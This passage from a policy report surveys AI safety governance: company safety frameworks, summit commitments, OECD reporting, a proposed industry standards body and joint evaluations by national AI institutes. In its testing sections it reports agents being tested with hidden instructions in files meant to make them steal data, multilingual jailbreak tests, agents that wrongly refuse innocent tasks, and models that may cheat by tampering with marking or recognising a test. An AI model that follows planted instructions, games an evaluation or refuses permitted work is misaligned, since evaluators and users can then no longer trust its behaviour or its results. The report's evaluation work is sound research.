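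Suppose testers give three groups of 100 novices a harmless laboratory task similar to one step in making a weapon. Five people succeed with the tools of 2021, 25 with today's free tools, and 30 with the new model. The model adds 25 successes by OpenAI's measure, which uses the 2021 tools as the baseline, but only 5 by Amazon's, if today's free tools include AI models that anyone can download. The model passes xAI's test if it refuses 97 of every 100 restricted questions, regardless of how many novices succeed or how capable it would be if someone got round the refusals.

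A government that received all three results could not tell which company's model was the most dangerous. OpenAI and Amazon also do not say how many extra successes would count as "meaningful" or "material", so even two companies with the same baseline could reach different conclusions. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that the risks, threat models and thresholds vary between frameworks.

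The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. With a moving baseline like Amazon's, each new model can add little to what is already available, and so stay below the threshold, while the number of people who could make a weapon keeps rising. A moving baseline is reasonable for a single company's decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is free. But it works badly as a rule for all companies, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this problem, though testers must recreate the tools of 2021 to use it.

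*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) raises a similar concern about frameworks that tie a company's standards to its competitors' behaviour. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise. The paper also gives the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. A threshold that governments set for everyone would meet both concerns, and the governments at Seoul had said they would work on one.

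### Following the frameworks and rewriting them

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the scale is deliberately demanding, and the Seoul text never required companies to match the nuclear industry. A more useful figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing answer on each criterion. Each of those answers was already in at least one company's framework, so a lack of known methods does not explain most of the gap between 18% and 54%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

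All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let external evaluators report their findings without interference. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing, which allows a company to carry on without breaking its framework.

The study scored only the text of the frameworks, so its scores don't show whether companies follow them or have good practices that the frameworks leave out. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final framework, published a month after the model, dropped those thresholds and replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may"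 give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

Nobody outside xAI can say whether the company removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them or for another reason, such as having concluded that they were badly chosen. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to explain such changes, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these.

The study found the same lack of explanation at Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of the company's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible for a decision. However, Version 3.0 was the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four risk areas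 that the study looked for.

Anthropic's change was larger, though the company explained it at length. Version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. By November 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Anthropic had followed the Seoul rule on explaining changes, but that rule covers changes to how a company meets the commitments, and it is doubtful that it also covers dropping part of one. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high contains no exception for competition.

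Other large developers have moved in the same direction. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index also records that these four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. But it describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

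California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. These fines make firm promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to make fewer of them.

### The governments' promise on thresholds

Governments set themselves the same deadline. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They planned to work with companies, scientists and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. China took part in the discussions but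 did not sign.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* overstated the agreement when it announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The countries' statement expresses a plan and an ambition, but it does not assign any minister, institute or working group to write a draft. Under the companies' commitments, by contrast, each signatory was to produce its own document.

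The ministers agreed on some of the risks such thresholds should cover. They named models that help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. But they did not say how much help or evasion would cross a threshold.

Giving companies and governments the same deadline was also a problem. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set those at which risks became severe. Because both were due before the same summit, companies could not build on the governments' thresholds and each had to choose its own. This helps explain why OpenAI, Amazon and xAI adopted three different tests for biological risk.

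Governments may have drafted proposals for thresholds, but the final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris contains none and does not mention the plan to develop them.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit was the natural occasion to check which companies had published their frameworks. The summit's statement praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but its only mention of the companies' promises is "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". It does not give the number of frameworks published, name the companies that had published nothing, or set them a new deadline. Its priorities include access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainability.

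RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Chloé Touzet, says the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Officials did discuss the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a "Trust in AI" track that covered them along with the network of safety institutes and the scientific report. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* therefore overstates the problem when it accuses the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. However, almost nothing from the discussion appears in the statement that leaders signed.

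The Paris summit's statement had 61 signatories, counting regional blocs, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed it, though it had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The United States did not sign. Britain, which had gathered the companies' signatures in Seoul for the frameworks due in Paris, also refused. A British spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance".

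When governments met again in New Delhi in February 2026, the deadline had passed a year earlier. The New Delhi Declaration was not legally binding, so it could not require companies that had missed the deadline to publish their frameworks. METR, SaferAI and other private groups continued to track the companies. These groups can publish a list of missing frameworks but have no power to make companies write them. The Paris Call of November 2026 has since built on the Seoul commitments.

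## The G7 reporting framework and the standards body proposed at Évian

At Seoul, each company promised to write its own safety framework. The G7 had started from a common text, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI produced by the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to find out what companies were doing to follow the code. The OECD did this by asking every company the same questions.

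### The code and the questionnaire

The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions. Under the first, developers identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using methods such as red-teaming and independent testing. Under the second, they look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. Other actions include publicly reporting what a system can and cannot do and sharing information about incidents. The code does not specify any tests, thresholds or dates.

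In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 called on the OECD to find ways to monitor the voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). This monitoring tracks companies rather than models. The OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

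CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's seven areas as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. Questions on risk assessment, risk management and incident reporting cover testing and monitoring. These questions all concern an organisation's practices, so a developer can explain how it red-teams its models without revealing the results.

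The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, but says it does not review, screen or verify the content. Listing an organisation does not mean that the OECD endorses it or certifies that it follows the code. Organisations must also leave out confidential and sensitive information, which probably excludes much of what an outside evaluator would most want to know about a dangerous capability.

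The OECD encourages annual updates. It set a deadline of 15 April 2025 for the first round, with no penalty for missing it. Of the first 19 reports, 14 are dated on or before the deadline, including five on the day itself, and the other five are dated within eight days after it. A deadline therefore seems to speed up reporting by organisations that have already decided to take part, though the dates can't show whether it persuaded any others to join. Organisations may now file at any time, but the OECD will include only reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

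### Sixty reports

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations.

| Reports | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 25 | 35 |
| From signatories of the Seoul commitments | 5 | 5 |
| From the United States | 7 | 7 |
| From Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From France | 0 | 10 |

The Seoul signatories that filed in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2026 Cohere filed for the first time, and Amazon had not filed again. This assumes that Google filed again in 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never filed, and neither has any Chinese developer. Of the 25 organisations that filed in the first year, 16 had sent an update, which is a fair rate for a voluntary exercise.

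The OECD's analysis of the first 20 organisations found that their approaches to identifying and evaluating risk are as diverse as the areas of concern. Many are developing more sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD press release reposted by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York. The OECD also sees a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency, but that is hard to conclude from this sample because every organisation in it had volunteered to be transparent.

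Researchers for Brookings studied the first round of reporting using the reports, a survey and interviews. They found that the flexible format let very different organisations take part, and that those organisations benefited internally from the exercise. But the format also made the reports hard to compare, even though they answered common questions, and it was unclear who was supposed to read them. The researchers recommended stronger verification, among other changes.

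### The May 2026 update

The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of its digital ministers. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes Version 2.0 as open to organisations across the AI "value chain", including those that only deploy other companies' systems. Organisations that filed reports in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP, a legal research company and a Korean preparatory school that had also filed in 2025.

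Ten of the 19 newcomers are French. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and no French organisation had filed a report the year before, so the French government may have encouraged organisations in the country to file. Mistral, the French company whose models are closest to the frontier, did not file.

Including deployers is useful for monitoring because a transport operator or a hospital will see some failures that the developer never hears about. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at the July 2026 expert meeting discussed how the updated framework draws on additional data sources, alongside efforts to get organisations to use the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. If a hospital and a developer file the same failure under the same heading, someone can add up the cases. This part of the Hiroshima process comes closest to shared monitoring. The wider membership has changed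 little for the testing of frontier models, though, because five Seoul signatories filed in each year.

The G7 leaders met at Évian a month after the update, and none of their texts mentioned the process. Reports continued anyway, and 19 of the 35 filed in 2026 are for the third and fourth quarters. But a voluntary scheme with no checks depends heavily on political attention, which at Évian went to a proposed standards body instead.

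### What the company heads proposed

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the summit, the heads of several AI companies had a closed-door lunch with the leaders. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body", ideally in "close cooperation with the international democratic community" (quoted in Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

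Amodei also wanted to leave China out, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The coalition he described would cooperate on structured access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Altman asked for an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to OpenAI. The two proposals seem hard to reconcile, because China builds frontier models and is unlikely to accept tests from a body designed to exclude it.

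The proposal also came at an awkward time, days after the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. The cut-off gave governments that import their AI more reason to want a say in how it is tested, but also more reason to doubt that an American-led body would give them one. A common test would not have protected them, because a country can lose access to a model even if it fully trusts the test results. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, nevertheless agreed that the United States could take the lead on standards, according to CNBC's sources.

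Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote the Brookings commentary two weeks after the lunch. He thought the G7 should accept the offer only if governments and civil society took part in writing the standards along with the companies, and if the standards were enforceable, as international rules on money laundering and bank capital are in practice.

Wheeler also distinguished technical standards, which specify how things work, from behavioural standards, which govern how companies act. He suspected that the companies would prefer to stop at technical standards, which would look like accountability without providing it. His examples of behavioural standards mostly concern competition, such as fair access to computing power for smaller firms, and would do nothing to show whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

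Wheeler's condition on enforcement applies easily to safety tests, but the distinction applies less well, because technical choices about a test can determine what a company must do. For example, the number of attempts a model gets at each task can determine whether the developer has to act. So Wheeler's case for outside participation is, if anything, stronger for technical standards than he suggests.

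### From Évian to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies had in mind a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Thomas (2026), who proposed a similar body for AI in April, says that Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". Hassabis followed with an essay on 14 July and told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

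Hassabis proposed that a board of independent technical experts review models under federal oversight. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on test protocols for areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Industry would pay for most of the body's work, since skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick also supported a FINRA-like body for AI.

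Federal oversight was then removed from the plan. The White House had drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, according to a Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

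On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together on a standards body. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

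李 gives the fullest summary of the planned functions. SAFA would support third-party tests before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. It would also set criteria for which models need assessment. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to those resources, but nobody had worked out how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

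The group had also not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Candidates for the leading posts included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

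As of early December 2026, the companies had not announced SAFA's launch. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December under the White House accord. Unless SAFA moves very quickly, the companies will have chosen their auditors before there is a body to accredit those auditors.

Little remains of the international half of the Évian proposal, since none of SAFA's reported functions gives another government a role. SAFA could still matter abroad because its likely founders build many of the models that other countries use, but those countries would be accepting tests written by American industry rather than helping to write them.

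### Should developers write their own tests?

There are good reasons to let them, since developers know their models best and can update a test faster than a government can. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes the argument about speed, although the Examiner had attacked self-regulatory bodies as opaque and unaccountable a year earlier. Speed matters a great deal because new models can outgrow a test as quickly as they outgrew AISI's Zero Energy range.

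Another argument for a common body is that competition discourages thorough testing. A developer that delays a release to test thoroughly loses ground to rivals that don't, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested. An article in Lawfare calls this collective action problem the heart of AI risk and recommends self-regulatory bodies under federal supervision. SAFA could also fix a defect in the Seoul frameworks by choosing a single baseline for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons. OpenAI and Amazon now use different baselines.

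One objection is that companies will write tests they can pass. They could do this without cheating, by setting a generous threshold, allowing fewer attempts, or leaving out a risk that is awkward to measure, and each choice might be defensible on technical grounds. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His concern is who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has interests of his own, since Cohere's safety framework came last of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. But he has a point about SAFA's power to decide which models need an assessment. If the founders make that decision, they also decide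 which of their competitors have to pay for an assessment.

Common tests would help smaller developers if SAFA built them and lent them out cheaply, because almost any developer could afford to run its model on a range like Zero Energy but very few could afford to build one. The tests would hurt smaller developers if SAFA charged heavily for certificates that customers came to expect.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on enforcement. A brokerage firm generally cannot do business with the American public unless it belongs to FINRA, and FINRA can fine or expel it. The reports on SAFA describe no enforcement powers, and a developer that disliked a result could presumably leave. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can lose one without much harm. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving, and SAFA's staff would know this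 when deciding whether that company's model had crossed a threshold. Without a law behind it, SAFA would more closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which already lists support for standards among its core mandates.

Government oversight would not automatically solve this. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Foreign governments might well agree with him after the cut-off in June, since a supervisor that can block a model's export for political reasons is not an ideal guarantor of that model's test results.

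Splitting the job would probably work better. Developers could propose tests and supply the models, computing power and engineers, while people whose income does not depend on the developers set the threshold, choose the testers and see the full results. Hassabis's July design, with its independent board and federal oversight, was much closer to this than the September plan. The plan to accredit outside auditors would keep a little of that independence, provided the companies cannot drop an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

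In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in which it offered to work with developers and other governments on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute gets its budget from a government rather than from the companies whose models it has spent three years testing. But it said it was not seeking to impose requirements, so a developer could ignore its advice as easily as SAFA's.

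## Joint tests and shared guidance from the network of national AI institutes

Britain's institute also works with nine other public bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 and finished its first common guidance in July 2026. Its members have measured how much competent laboratories can disagree about the same model, which matters to any government considering whether to rely on someone else's results.

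### From AI safety to measurement science

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not a member. The ten launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement, published under the network's original name (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit and promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

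The network's launch brought a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI, the network's US member.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the network's name and narrowed their shared work to the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (2025) treats it as part of a trend. The British and American institutes had already dropped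 the word from their own names.

Members differ in how they describe the network's purpose. Britain's institute writes about trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The narrower remit probably makes it easier for such different governments to keep working together, since they can agree on how to calculate a score without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The United States did not take part in the joint test of July 2025, but it hosted the San Diego meeting five months later.

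### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer and a model may invent one. The American institute also ran MMMLU, a test in fourteen languages, on which the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The members knew that the first two tests were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to find out what happens when three laboratories run the same test. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results.

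| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after joint checks | SQuAD2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, written-out reasoning, detailed instructions |

The institutes had tried to run GSM8K the same way. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their first results still differed by more than six points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two technical details. One was the limit on how much text the model could produce, since a model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit. The other was how each team's program extracted the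 final answer from the model's text. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 after the team corrected for both.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 was larger, although nobody had made a mistake. The American team's score was more than nine points above the British team's after the Americans spent extra time improving their prompt. The American score is the better guide to what the model can do with a skilled user, but a casual user may get results closer to the British score.

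The British team reported its SQuAD2.0 score as 73.3 ± 0.4, and the American team reported 82.7 ± 0.3. Each margin covers only chance variation within one team's method. A minister who saw only one of these figures would think the uncertainty was less than half a point, when a different prompt could move the score by more than nine points.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, and Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model graded the answers, and then people fluent in each language graded them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across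 Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results without naming the two models.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Answers in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and all languages were within about 10 to 15% of it. However, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreak prompts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in several other languages.

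The automated grader was a bigger problem than the translations. It disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the automated grader accepted because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained how to store the hair. The automated grader passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

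*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, linked these disagreements especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures fit that explanation poorly, because Japanese has plenty of training data but had the most disagreement. The human graders may account for part of the pattern. Each institute graded its own languages, often with few people and little cross-checking, so one strict team could produce a high rate of disagreement by itself. The report's recommendations include clearer rules for borderline cases and blind grading.

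Translation raised a different difficulty because a request may be unlawful in one country and lawful in another. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts were no longer harmful in that context, such as one involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The British institute led a separate strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 tasks in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French government test. The institutes had apparently learned from the pilot. This time they agreed on their prompts and software before they started, and they reported that this saved them the work of reconciling results afterwards.

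### Agents, and faults in the test

In the third exercise, in July 2025, nine of the ten members moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by the UK on hacking.

In the first strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools for actions such as sending email or transferring money. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data. In the rest, the request was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

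The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. The smaller one passed 23% on average, and between 14% and 35% depending on the language. These figures are low compared with the second exercise, but not every failure was dangerous behavior. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in an execution failure. France's institute concluded that an overall pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret when a pass can mean different things.

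An agent can also appear safe because it is less capable. On leaks of sensitive information, the smaller agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's researchers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, since many more of its tool calls failed in that language. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

Two other models graded the agents, and they did worse than the grader had in February. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average and were too lenient in most languages. The human results in the report are also inconsistent, with the Canadian analysis putting the larger agent's pass rate in English at 57% and the French analysis putting it at 60%. The report does not explain the gap, but the two institutes may have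 treated ungradable tasks differently.

The hacking strand partly examined how test settings affect results. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones, then changed one setting at a time. In one set of baseline runs, the models solved about 10% and 8% of Cybench, and about 68% and 57% of Intercode. Most of the changes made little difference. For example, doubling the limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) produced almost no extra successes. This may not hold for stronger models, which can make better use of extra tokens.

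Chance affected the results much more. Each model got ten attempts at every Intercode challenge. On roughly half the challenges, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so its score depended heavily on how the testers counted attempts.

Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. The instructions for one challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The models could often have worked around the faults, so the faults did not cause all of these failures. But a government that used the scores to rule out a dangerous ability would have been relying partly on broken tests.

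The report of the exercise also contains a slip. Its statistical analysis found that model E got worse as testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more varied, while model F hardly changed. The list of key findings attributes the decline to model F, and the British institute's summary repeats the mistake. It does little harm because the models are anonymous, but if they had been named, an evaluator who read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model's settings.

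### Who ran the models

Not every member of the network tested models in the joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each institute did in each exercise, based on the published reports. Singapore and the UK led all or part of every exercise and ran models in each. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third. The reports document no model runs by Kenya or Canada.

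Kenya's part grew during 2025. In February its researchers graded answers in Kiswahili, and in July they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, meaning that a country can contribute to an evaluation without being able to choose, run or repeat one. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

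They caution that a report may leave out work that an institute did, and that Canada or Kenya may have preferred the role it had. Splitting up the work is also efficient, since ten institutes running identical tests would waste money. But mutual recognition of results depends on somebody being able to check them, and a member that has never run a shared test is poorly placed to do so.

Adan and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that the automated graders worked worst for the participants with the least control over them. They point out that in July 2025 the graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili fits this pattern, but Singapore, which led the strand, handled the analysis of Hindi, and in February the worst disagreement had been in Japanese, the language of a co-leader.

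The study looked for published joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. All three therefore came before Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated attack in April 2026, and the Network has yet to publish a joint test of any model that strong.

### What evaluators should do under the 2026 guidance

At San Diego the members moved from running tests to writing guidance on how to run them. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should set clear objectives, describe each evaluation separately, and make their main findings understandable to non-specialists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a fuller version, followed in July, when the members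 met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The 20-page document is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and score them automatically.

If a ministry hires an independent laboratory to test whether a model can spot security flaws in short pieces of code, the laboratory first has to find out why the ministry wants to know. A ministry that plans to check its own software with the model needs to know how the model performs in ordinary use, while one that is worried about attackers needs to know the best performance a determined user could get.

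Next the laboratory defines its "construct", the ability it wants to measure. It might require the model to name the flaw and the line where it occurs, and treat writing an attack to exploit the flaw as a separate ability outside the test. It should also try to separate skills that could be confused. For example, a model that fails on an unfamiliar programming language may be good at spotting flaws in a familiar one.

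The laboratory then chooses a benchmark. It should read some of the items itself, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and find out how well people do on them. Items from public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score could reflect memory. According to the guidance, evaluators should also justify using automatic marking, because those who insist on it tend to measure whatever a computer can mark. Automatic marking probably makes sense for the code test, as long as the laboratory compares a sample of the computer's marks with human ones, which the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

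The next step is the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The guidance separates how a model produces answers from how the laboratory marks them. Marking should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model can lower another's performance.

This distinction explains the pilot's results. The GSM8K gap came from unintended differences in limits and marking, which the institutes were right to remove. The SQuAD2.0 gap came mainly from different ways of prompting, which the guidance permits. Two laboratories could therefore follow the guidance and still report scores nine points apart. If governments want to attach a threshold to a score, they will have to agree on the purpose of the test and on how hard the testers should try.

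During elicitation, the laboratory tries different prompts and settings, records what it changed and why, and notes whether the model's safeguards were on. It should not tune its method on the items used for the final score. The guidance calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

If the laboratory tries 20 prompts on 50 items, and the model's true success rate is 60% with every prompt, chance alone will typically move each score by about 7 points in either direction. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would be about 73% on average, and by reporting it the laboratory would overstate the model's success rate by 13 points. The real effect would be somewhat smaller because the prompts share the same items.

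The laboratory then writes and labels its code, starts with small runs, and keeps complete logs of what the model and the automated grader produced. It also records the exact model version, the company that hosted the model, and every setting. The three institutes in the pilot eventually found the cause of their GSM8K gap by swapping code and transcripts, but they could have found it much sooner with such records.

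Under the guidance, evaluators should debug throughout the process. They should read transcripts, especially of failures, and look for models that cheat by searching for the answers online or tampering with the marking. They should report any sign that the model recognised the test, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They should also compare their early results with published ones, because a host can serve a degraded version of a model that scores worse than the original. These checks would probably have caught the misnamed file in the July 2025 exercise.

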